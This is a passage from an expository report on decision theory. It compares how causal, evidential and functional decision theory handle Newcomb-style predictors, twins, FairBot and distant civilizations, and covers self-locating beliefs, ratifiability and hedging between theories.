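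The last column never changes because 0.8 is the slope of Dorothea's ex ante payoff, 2.1 + 0.8p. In every case the causal advantage of cooperating is that slope divided by the total weight. Cooper and colleagues' main theorem rests on the general version of this fact. If the dependence functions are differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under Generalised Generalised Thirding exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise the ex ante expected payoff. No shift raises that payoff if the policy is already ex ante optimal, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. The proof follows the one for exact copies, with the weights measuring how far each dependant's policy moves when yours does.

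### What this changes for partners who run nothing

The predictor who reads traits and is right 60% of the time can now be treated like a simulator. Assume that its response is a straight line, so that it fills the box with probability 0.4 + 0.2p when you one-box with probability p. Give the prediction and your own act a weight of 1 each, and let your act at the place of the prediction fill the box with probability 0.6 if you one-box and 0.4 if you two-box. Your credence that you are at the place of the prediction is one half, and the advantage of one-boxing is

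½ × 0.2 × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $99,500.

Multiplying this advantage by the total weight of 2 gives $199,000, the difference between what one-boxers and two-boxers win on average. The equally accurate predictor that simulates you with probability 0.2 gave a causal thirder an advantage of about $165,833. Multiplying that by its total weight of 1.2 again gives $199,000. With the new beliefs, CDT recommends one-boxing against both predictors.

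The same holds for twins. If your twin's response is linear with dependence d, your ex ante payoff in the standard prisoner's dilemma changes with p at the rate 3d − 2. A causal reasoner with these beliefs therefore cooperates if d is above two thirds and defects if it is below, the same threshold as EDT. In the donation game with a million distant civilizations, the causal reasoner adds up a million slight sensitivities and gives the $5 if the dependence exceeds 0.0000025. Neither the twin nor the civilizations need to have heard of the reasoner.

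If a partner's response is nonlinear, your causal reason to cooperate depends on the slope at the policy you expect to follow, not on the difference between the partner's behaviour when you always cooperate and when you always defect. Theodora's first dependence function rises from 1/6 to 5/6 but is flat at both ends. If Dorothea is certain to cooperate, being one of the imagined copies therefore gives her no causal reason to do so, and the best policy must include some defection.

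## Where as-if simulations fail

Cooper and colleagues assume that the partner's response to your policy has no jumps, and that every dependant randomises independently of the others. They prove that their result fails if either assumption is dropped. Even when both hold, a causal reasoner can settle on a bad policy, and a strict causalist can object to the beliefs themselves.

### The poisoned wine

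Someone gives you a bottle of wine. Yesterday a predictor considered whether there was any chance you would drink it, and poisoned it if there was. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100.

Let p be your probability of drinking. If p is 0, the wine is good. If p is above 0, the wine is poisoned and your expected payoff is −100p. The best policy is therefore never to drink.

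Suppose you are a causal reasoner who expects to follow this policy. There are three places where you might be:

- **The predictor's place.** Your act determines whether the bottle contains poison. You expect not to drink from it later, so both acts are worth 0.
- **In front of good wine.** Drinking is worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0.
- **In front of poisoned wine.** Drinking is worth −100. But the predictor never poisons the wine of someone who is certain to abstain, so you have no chance of being here.

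Drinking therefore looks better as long as you have some credence in facing the bottle, however you divide your credence between the first two places. The best policy is not ratifiable. No other policy is ratifiable either, because if you expect to drink with any positive probability, you expect poison and would rather abstain.

Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens under every theory of self-locating belief that is faithful and not fanciful. A theory is *faithful* if it always gives you some credence in being each exact copy of you that has a chance of existing, and if, supposing you are that copy, it treats your doing an act as making the copy more likely to do it. Your own body counts as such a copy. A theory is *fanciful* if it sometimes gives you credence in being at a place that has no chance of existing under the policy you expect to follow.

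Giving up either condition would make abstaining ratifiable. An unfaithful theory could make you certain that you are at the predictor's place, where you are indifferent. A fanciful theory could give you a small credence that you face poisoned wine. It would be enough for this to be a hundredth of your credence that you face good wine, but you would know that your fear was groundless.

The difficulty comes from the jump at p = 0, not from the predictor's sensitivity. If the predictor instead ran 1,000 copies of you and poisoned the wine whenever any of them drank, the best policy would be to drink about once in 200,000 times, and a causal thirder could follow it.

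### A response that rounds your policy

Some theories of self-locating belief, including one version of halfing, let you update on your own existence when you predict what will happen at later places. Cooper and colleagues show that these theories also fail on the poisoned wine problem, provided they give no credence to acts that have no chance of occurring. Cooper and colleagues then use a different problem to remove that condition too.

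Suppose a device decides twice whether to press a button. Each time, it presses with your probability of pressing, rounded down to the nearest tenth. You get 1 if it presses exactly once, nothing if it never presses, and u if it presses twice. If u is 0, the best pressing probability for the device is 0.5, so every policy from 0.5 up to but not including 0.6 is optimal. The same policies are optimal if u is 0.1.

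A policy of 0.55 is ratifiable only if pressing and not pressing look equally good. If they look equally good when u is 0, one will look better than the other when u is 0.1, unless you think your act has no effect on what the device does. Cooper and colleagues don't allow self-locating beliefs to depend on the payoffs, so you can't adjust your beliefs to make the acts look equally good again. A theory that always made the best policy ratifiable would therefore have to treat your act as having no effect. But then every policy that mixes the two acts would be ratifiable, however bad it was. The same argument works if the device rounds to the nearest thousandth and so responds almost as an exact copy would.

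### Copies that share a coin

The box-buying problem shows why the dependants must randomise independently. You may pay $1 for one of two boxes. The predictor runs a single copy of you and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't buy. If the copy buys neither, the predictor puts the $3 in a random box.

If you and the copy can each toss a separate coin, the best policy is to buy a box at random. You find the $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy for a causal thirder.

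Now suppose that the copy's coin always lands the same way as yours. You and the copy always buy the same box, so that box is always empty. The best policy is to buy nothing, but a causal reasoner won't follow it. If you are the real buyer, the box that the copy is less likely to buy contains the money with probability at least one half, so buying it has an expected gain of at least $0.50. If you are the copy and expect the real buyer to buy nothing, you are indifferent between your options. Buying therefore looks better as long as you have some credence in being the real buyer, so you buy and lose $1.

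Cooper and colleagues also ask whether a causal reasoner could choose to buy nothing if it started with different beliefs about what it will do, even if that choice wasn't ratifiable. It couldn't, because a reasoner that thinks the other instance is more likely to buy box 1 prefers box 2, whether it is real or simulated.

The proof for exact copies works only if a slight shift in policy almost never changes two acts at once. If the copies share a coin, their acts always change together. The causal sum then includes the gain from buying when the copy doesn't, which never happens, and omits the loss when both buy. A program that takes its random numbers from a stored seed has this problem if the predictor copies the seed along with the code.

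### Partners who require a proof

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that you do, so its response can change abruptly with your policy. Suppose that your code may randomise, cooperating with probability p, and that FairBot always finds a proof if p = 1. It then cooperates if p = 1 and defects if p is any lower. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, your expected payoff is 3 if p = 1 and 2 − 2p otherwise, so your best policy is to cooperate with certainty.

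Generalised Generalised Thirding can't supply beliefs at this policy, because its weights must match the slope of the partner's response, and the response has no slope at p = 1. Some self-locating beliefs would still make cooperation ratifiable. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are original to this report and unpublished.

Let c be your credence that you are at FairBot's place, where your act settles what FairBot does. You expect to cooperate. If you are at FairBot's place, cooperating raises your payoff from 0 to 3. If you are at your own place, it lowers your payoff from 5 to 3. Cooperating looks better if

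3c > 2(1 − c), which means c > 0.4.

These beliefs are faithful as long as c is below 1, and they aren't fanciful, because both places are certain to occur. The theorem about the wine doesn't exclude them, because FairBot's act affects your payoff whatever you do. In the wine problem, whether the predictor poisoned the wine makes no difference to you if you abstain, so credence in being the predictor can't give you a reason to abstain.

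It is harder to say what c should be. If you imagine that FairBot runs one copy of you, c is one half. If you imagine that it runs nine copies and cooperates only if all of them do, c is 0.9. Both are above 0.4. But suppose that FairBot finds the proof only with probability r. Certain cooperation is then worth 3r and certain defection is worth 2, so cooperating is the better policy only if r is above two thirds. A causal reasoner who expects to cooperate will continue to do so if

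3rc > 2(1 − c).

With c at one half, this also requires r to be above two thirds. With c at 0.9, r only has to be above about 0.07, so you could cooperate even when cooperating was worth 0.3 and defecting was worth 2. Where a response has a slope, the slope links the weight on the partner's place to the effect of your act there, but here nothing links them. The only reason to prefer one half is that it gives the same answer as comparing the two policies directly.

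Critch and colleagues' more forgiving variant of FairBot cooperates with probability q if it can prove that you cooperate with at least that probability. Let q be 0.95, and assume that the proof is always available when the claim is true. Your best policy is then to cooperate with probability 0.95, which is worth 2.95 to you. You will follow this policy only if both acts look equally good, which requires c to be exactly 0.4 if your act at the partner's place settles what the partner does. If the partner's cooperation were worth 4 to you instead of 3, the best policy would be the same, but c would have to be one third. Changing how much your act influences the partner doesn't help, because the same influence would have to make both acts look equally good at either payoff. So no faithful beliefs that are independent of the payoffs can make the best policy ratifiable in both cases.

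### Ratifiable policies that are bad

The main theorem guarantees that the best policy is ratifiable, but not that a causal reasoner will follow it. The theorem's condition, that no slight shift raises the expected payoff to first order, also holds at lower peaks of the payoff curve and at the bottom of a valley, where the curve is flat. Dorothea's first problem has one lower peak and one valley. The last column of the table assumes that she becomes more inclined towards whichever act looks better.

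| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | If her expectation drifts slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | She returns to 0 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | She moves away, down to 0 or up to 0.88 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | She returns to 0.88 |

Dorothea is unlikely to stick with the worst policy, since any doubt about it would lead her to a different one. Always defecting is stable, and she will settle on it if she starts out expecting to cooperate less than 36% of the time.

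A causal reasoner can lose a lot even when the simulations are real. In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem with three simulations, the best policy is worth just over $1,000,000. But suppose you expect every instance of you to take both boxes. If you are simulated, one-boxing changes nothing, because the other two simulations outvote you. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. So every instance takes both boxes, and you leave with $1,000. Always two-boxing is also ratifiable under the formula Neal uses to find the best policy.

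You could avoid this by comparing the ratifiable policies and picking the one with the highest ex ante payoff. But you could make that comparison without any self-locating beliefs, and it can be hard to make. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies agents who forget what they have already done, and calls their ratifiable policies "CDT equilibria". It is NP-complete to tell whether such a problem has a policy worth at least a given amount or whether every policy falls short by some margin, so no known method can do this quickly in every case. Optimisation algorithms are much better suited to finding CDT equilibria. A program could therefore find a ratifiable policy and have no practical way to check whether a much better one exists.

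Using ever larger polls to approximate a partner increases the number of ratifiable policies. Cooper and colleagues point out that you can add tiny ripples to an approximate response without moving it far from the true one. If your payoff is the partner's probability of doing what you want, the payoff curve is flat at the top and bottom of every ripple, and the policies there are all ratifiable. With smaller and more closely spaced ripples, any policy can be the limit of ratifiable ones. Ratifiable policies approach an ex ante optimal policy whichever sequence of approximations you choose, and Cooper and colleagues think this is true of few other policies.

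### Why believe you are somewhere nothing runs?

A strict causalist can object to the method even where the mathematics works. The method's input, the dependence function, includes links that your policy doesn't cause. CDT was designed to leave such links out of the value of an act, but the method puts them back in as a belief about where you are. An evidential reasoner could find the best policy without that belief.

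The beliefs are also odd in themselves. In the case of the twins with differently coloured shoes, suppose yours are red, your twin's are blue, and your twin is certain to match your choice. Ordinary thirding gives you no credence in being your twin once you look down. Cooper and colleagues' rule still gives you a credence of one half, and cooperating looks better by 0.5. So you must believe that you may be the twin in blue shoes while seeing that yours are red. You must also still want a high payoff for the twin in red, although the twin in blue wants a high payoff for themselves. The original simulation argument requires neither, because the copy sees what you see and, as Neal assumes, cares about the real you.

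Cooper and colleagues justify ignoring shoe colour by suggesting that whether you identify with something might depend only on how it behaves or functions, and shoe colour has no effect on how your twin decides. They also say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies themselves. Their ban on beliefs that vary with the payoffs supports this, because someone who adopted beliefs only to get money would want to adjust them whenever the payoffs changed.

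This reply is most plausible for a perfect match. A trait-reader that is right 60% of the time resembles an occasional simulator only in its responses. The original argument relies on functionalism about minds, which concerns the internal workings that produce a response, and the two predictors' internal workings have nothing in common. A causalist can therefore accept that a simulation of you is you and still deny that the trait-reader contains anything that could be you.

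Neal's 2026 paper takes this position, and his story about two embezzlers raises a further difficulty for the as-if beliefs. The embezzlers, Alice and Sue, come from the same population, and Alice thinks she is typical of it. Her choice is evidence about Sue's only because she doesn't know what share of the population cooperates. If every share seems equally likely to her, the dependence between their choices is 1/3, as in Hofstadter's game. If she knows as much as if she had seen a thousand cases, half of them cooperative, the dependence is about 0.001.

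To match this change, as Alice learns more about other embezzlers, either her as-if credence in being at Sue's place or the effect of her act there must fall almost to zero, even though nothing about Sue has changed. If Sue were running a copy of Alice, learning about other people would not make Alice less likely to be the copy.

Because the method accepts any dependence, it also reproduces evidential advice that many people find absurd. Neal imagines a selfish voter who is both tolerant and conscientious, and who supports the liberal candidate. Most conscientious people support the conservative. The voter's decision is evidence only about whether other conscientious people will vote. EDT therefore recommends staying at home, even if voting is no burden, because deciding to vote would be bad news about the result. A causal reasoner with the as-if beliefs would stay at home too, because they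 would have some credence in being in another conscientious person's position, where deciding to vote would probably add a vote for the conservative.

The method also doesn't determine how confident you should be that you are in your partner's position, since in Dorothea's second problem every credence from 0.47 up to nearly 1 leads to the same advice. *Against Self-Location* (2024) discusses the view that rationality never dictates credences purely about where you are in the world, so any consistent set of them is permissible. On that view, Dorothea may choose 0.47 or 0.95, but she may also give zero credence to being in one of Theodora's awakenings, in which case CDT recommends defecting.

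## Other reasons to cooperate when no one simulates you

A causal reasoner that refuses to believe it might be in a simulation no one is running has no reason to cooperate with a twin, a distant civilization, or a partner that predicts it by reading its traits. It can accept this and defend defecting. Otherwise, it needs a different decision theory, or enough doubt about causal decision theory to give some weight to another.

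### The causalist's defence

Cooperators earn more on average than defectors when their partners' choices are closely linked to their own. The causalist replies that this is only because cooperators more often have cooperative partners. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, every cooperator would have earned 2 more by defecting, whatever their partner chose.

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally and there was no million in the box when they chose. He calls irrationality "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) traces a similar defence to the philosopher James Joyce's work of 1999, in which one-boxing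 can't put money in the box, just as giving up smoking can't remove Susan's condition.

Evidentialists sometimes need this defence too. In *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe tells the richer Erica that comparing their winnings is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. She then reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. EDT also recommends taking both boxes in that game, since your choice gives no evidence about contents you can already see. But if the predictor fills the second box only for people who would leave the thousand behind when they see both boxes full, those people end up richer than evidential reasoners.

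The evidentialist can answer that your choice should depend on what you should expect when you make it, and that seeing the money changes what you should expect. Lewis conceded that the argument about riches ends in a standoff. He tried to construct a predictor who would make evidential reasoners poor in the same way. This predictor announces that it will leave a million only for people whose choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Suppose that choice is one-boxing. Then one-boxers can expect a million, which makes one-boxing rational by that standard, a contradiction. The same happens if the irrational choice is two-boxing. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and one-boxing is irrational after all. The predictor's policy is therefore impossible if you know about it and can't see the money. An evidentialist can consistently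 hold that a predictor who openly makes causal reasoners poor exposes a fault in CDT.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes a problem, devised by Ahmed, that involves no predictor. You must take one of two bets on P, the claim that earlier events causally determine that you will now take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. You can't influence the past, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1.

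Some causalists amend their theory to handle this case, and Joyce has questioned whether it is a genuine decision problem. The case strongly supports cooperating with an exact copy, because there, too, one of the outcomes that CDT considers can't happen. It gives less support to cooperating with a trait-reader who is right 60% of the time, since you could quite possibly defect while your partner cooperates.

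### Choosing the output of a procedure

EDT also runs into trouble because it counts any correlation. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine that you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you will refuse. If you pay, you can infer that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. People who always pay have termites as often as people who always refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they get the letter.

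In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) agree with Lewis that EDT recommends "managing the news", but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this. Other theories also recommend one-boxing there, and some of them do not recommend paying for good news about termites.

Functional decision theory (FDT) provides one such reason. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes your beliefs and goals and selects an act. In their theory, you should choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky proposed an earlier theory of this kind, timeless decision theory, in 2010, and he and Soares also name Drescher's 2006 work as a forerunner.

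The theory depends on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo will both show 7336 when they add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but their displays depend on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because replacing the one in Paris with a green one would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

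CDT and FDT rank acts with nearly the same formula. For each act a, they compute the following expected values:

- **CDT:** E(V | do(Act = a))
- **FDT:** E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, and "do" means setting a variable to a chosen value and updating only what depends on it. CDT applies "do" to your physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of your decision function, given your beliefs P, your observations x and a map G of what depends on what. That output determines both the predictor's forecast and your act. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Whether you have termites doesn't depend on the function's output, so FDT recommends refusing to pay.

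Unlike the simulation argument, FDT doesn't depend on your credence about which instance you are. An FDT reasoner can know that it is the real chooser and still treat its choice as settling the prediction. The other instance doesn't have to care about you either. Two selfish copies in identical rooms have no causal reason to cooperate, but an FDT reasoner in either room compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 2 for mutual defection, so it cooperates. If the copies wear differently coloured shoes, Generalised Generalised Thirding requires each to believe that it might be the other, but FDT does not.

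FDT also covers partners who predict by proof. FairBot looks for a proof about what your code outputs, so if it can find one, its action depends on that output. A predictor who reads genes or library records seems more like the pink calculators, because nothing in those records computes your function. A predictor who uses a table of how often each category of people one-boxes is a harder case, because the table summarises the choices of people who may have reasoned much as you do. Whether FDT recommends one-boxing against such a predictor depends on how similar FDT requires their reasoning to be to yours.

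FDT has a drawback that EDT avoids. It recommends leaving the thousand behind even when you can see that both boxes are full, because the predictor would have left the second box empty if your procedure took both. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in a desert. A driver who detects lies 99% of the time will rescue the hitchhiker only in return for an honest promise to pay $1,000 in the city. Once in the city, a causal or evidential reasoner has nothing to gain by paying, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them in the desert. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider inconsistent. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that critics have devised variants in which FDT's advice looks even stranger.

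### Partners who are only similar

FDT is clearest when your partner computes the same function on the same inputs, but most twins don't. If your twin has slightly different beliefs, it computes the function on different inputs, and nothing in FDT's formula determines whether changing your output would change your twin's. Levinstein and Soares say that a twin who runs "a close approximation" of your algorithm would choose as you do, but they accept that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* guesses that FDT's proponents at least want it to recommend cooperating with near-copies.

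The missing definition of subjunctive dependence can change FDT's advice. Suppose you are 60% confident that your twin runs exactly your procedure on the same inputs, and that otherwise your choices are linked only through a shared upbringing, with a dependence of 0.5. The total dependence is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so in the standard prisoner's dilemma an evidential reasoner expects to gain 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4 by cooperating. An FDT reasoner who counts only exact matches expects to lose 0.2. FDT would also recommend cooperating if more than a third of the link through upbringing counted as subjunctive dependence, but there is no agreed rule for how much of it counts.

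This difficulty is greater for distant civilizations. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory, which links them without any common cause. But evidential cooperation is worthwhile only between agents with different values, and values are inputs to the decision function. Oesterheld points out that agents with almost any goals can share a decision theory. This shows that they may compute the same function, but not that their outputs vary together. They might share a more abstract decision, such as whether to help others who reason this way, but FDT doesn't yet specify when two decisions are the same.

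Even when the function is the same, applying FDT requires knowing what depends on it, and the formula takes this map of dependencies, G, as given. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the lack of a method for finding these dependencies in raw data the theory's biggest open problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it may be. Researchers do have worked-out methods for inferring causal links from observation and experiment.

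The theory also seems to require reasoning about impossibilities. If your function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336, so asking what would happen if it output "defect" supposes something that can't be true. Kocurek, himself a causalist, thinks this problem arises only for agents who are certain which function they implement. Other agents can read "my decision procedure" as "whatever procedure I use", and they could have used a different one, so the supposition is possible. Few people have that certainty, but a program that can read its own source code might. For those who are certain, Kocurek thinks existing theories of reasoning from impossible suppositions could help, though he leaves open which is best. His reading doesn't settle what a merely similar partner would do, because you would still have to judge whether a change in your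 procedure would come with a change in theirs.

### A decision that causes the prediction

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argues for one-boxing without appealing to logical links. He separates a decision from the act that carries it out. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to see the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality as self-pitying.

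Spohn explains his idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend to. Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider. That decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking. The money is worth more than a few hours of illness, so a causal reasoner should decide to drink.

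Spohn suggests that in Newcomb's problem, your decision to one-box likewise causes both the prediction and your act. The decision comes before the prediction, so no cause runs backwards. As in FDT, one choice settles both, so you don't have to wonder whether you are a copy. But the links in Spohn's account are ordinary causal ones, which is why he still counts himself a causalist. He would advise someone with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer to smoke. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, he would advise against having that desire.

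Spohn's account faces a difficulty when you hear about the boxes only after the prediction. He answers that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating reveals this to you. He thinks commitments can be like beliefs you have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this answer may be the weak part of his account. But if you are still undecided when you reach the boxes, it is hard to see how your decision could have caused yesterday's prediction.

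Spohn says that his argument "stands and falls" with the possibility that decisions have effects other than the acts they lead to. His account covers a predictor who observed the effects of your settled way of choosing, even if it never simulated you. It could therefore cover some predictions from past behaviour, provided that the same commitment produced both the record and your present choice. It doesn't cover a DNA reading, because your decision didn't cause your genes, or a twin in another room or a distant civilization, because your decision has no effect on theirs.

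### Hedging between decision theories

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that if you are uncertain whether CDT or EDT is right, you should often act as EDT recommends, even if you think CDT is much more likely. The argument is that you should hedge, considering how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely it is to be right. When many others decide in a correlated way, much more is at stake on EDT, while the stakes on CDT stay the same.

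Suppose you have 5% credence in EDT and 95% in CDT, and you are playing the donation game with 10,000 partners, each with a dependence of 0.01 on your choice. Under EDT, your cooperating is worth an extra 10,000 × 0.01 × $2 = $200 from the others. Under CDT, that benefit has no weight. Under both theories, cooperating costs you $5. Weighted by your credences, cooperating gains 0.05 × $200 = $10 and costs $5, so you should cooperate.

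With smaller groups of partners, hedging usually requires much more confidence in EDT:

| Partner | Benefit by EDT's reckoning | Cost | Cooperate if credence in EDT is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact twin in the standard prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 19 others in the donation game, dependence 1/3 | $12.67 | $5 | 39% |
| 10,000 others in the donation game, dependence 0.01 | $200 | $5 | 2.5% |
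| A trait-reader who is right 60% of the time, in Newcomb's problem | $200,000 | $1,000 | 0.5% |

Hedging therefore gives a convinced causalist little reason to cooperate with one twin, however similar the two are. It matters most when there are many partners or the benefit is very large compared with what the causalist gives up by cooperating.

MacAskill and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box contains one dose of a life-saving cure and the opaque box contains ten doses or none. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing saves an expected 8.8 more lives according to EDT, and two-boxing saves one more according to CDT. With only 1% credence in EDT, you should still one-box if at least 1,025 other people face similar problems and your one-boxing is evidence that each of them is 1% more likely to one-box. These people never help you, so the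 argument assumes that you care about the lives they save. In the donation game, the others' cooperation benefits you, so even a selfish reasoner can hedge between EDT and CDT.

The case for hedging between CDT and EDT rests partly on examples. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box may contain $1 million. CDT is indifferent between the two choices, while one-boxing is worth $980,000 more according to EDT. Taking both boxes seems foolish here, even if you are 90% sure of CDT. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT.

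Hedging between EDT and CDT requires a common scale for their stakes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that finding one is easier than with rival moral theories, because EDT and CDT can use the same values for outcomes and disagree only about probabilities. Adding correlated people raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, so a critic could object that this scale favours EDT from the start. In reply, they describe an evil twin who faces your decision at half the stakes and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the good your charity does. One-boxing is then worth $4,800 under EDT, and two-boxing is worth $10,000 under CDT, so the scale doesn't guarantee higher stakes under EDT. But they also expect such cases to be rare once very many people's decisions correlate with yours, so in a large universe the wager would nearly always favour EDT.

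You can also doubt the rule for weighing theories. You might think it more likely that you should just follow the theory you find most credible. To weigh that view against hedging between theories, you would need a further rule, which you could also doubt, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

Another worry is that a tiny credence in EDT can decide what you should do. With a million partners at a dependence of 0.01, the benefit of cooperating is $20,000 according to EDT, and a credence of 0.025% is enough to favour it. If the universe is infinite, the stakes according to EDT grow without limit as you consider larger regions around you. By one way of comparing acts in infinite worlds, any credence in EDT above zero then favours the act it recommends. That method has a serious flaw, because it can conflict with the principle that a world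 is better if some people in it are better off and nobody is worse off.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that this would be a kind of Pascal's mugging for someone almost certain of CDT, but doubts that anyone should be so certain. Its earlier answer to the mugging objection was that many weak, independent links make the total benefit nearly certain. That doesn't help here, because adding partners makes it more certain that some of them cooperate when you do, but no more likely that this is a reason for you to cooperate. If a causalist has 5% credence in the theory that recommends cooperating, the wager is an ordinary gamble on a disputed question, but at 0.025%, refusing it only means not letting a theory they almost entirely reject decide what they do.

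If you doubt CDT, you may also divide your remaining credence between EDT and FDT. Suppose you give EDT 2% and FDT 3% in the game with 10,000 partners. If the partners' choices depend on yours in the way FDT requires, you can add the two credences, and cooperating gains 0.05 × $200 = $10 for a cost of $5. If the link is only statistical, it counts under EDT but not FDT, so the gain falls to 0.02 × $200 = $4 and you should defect.
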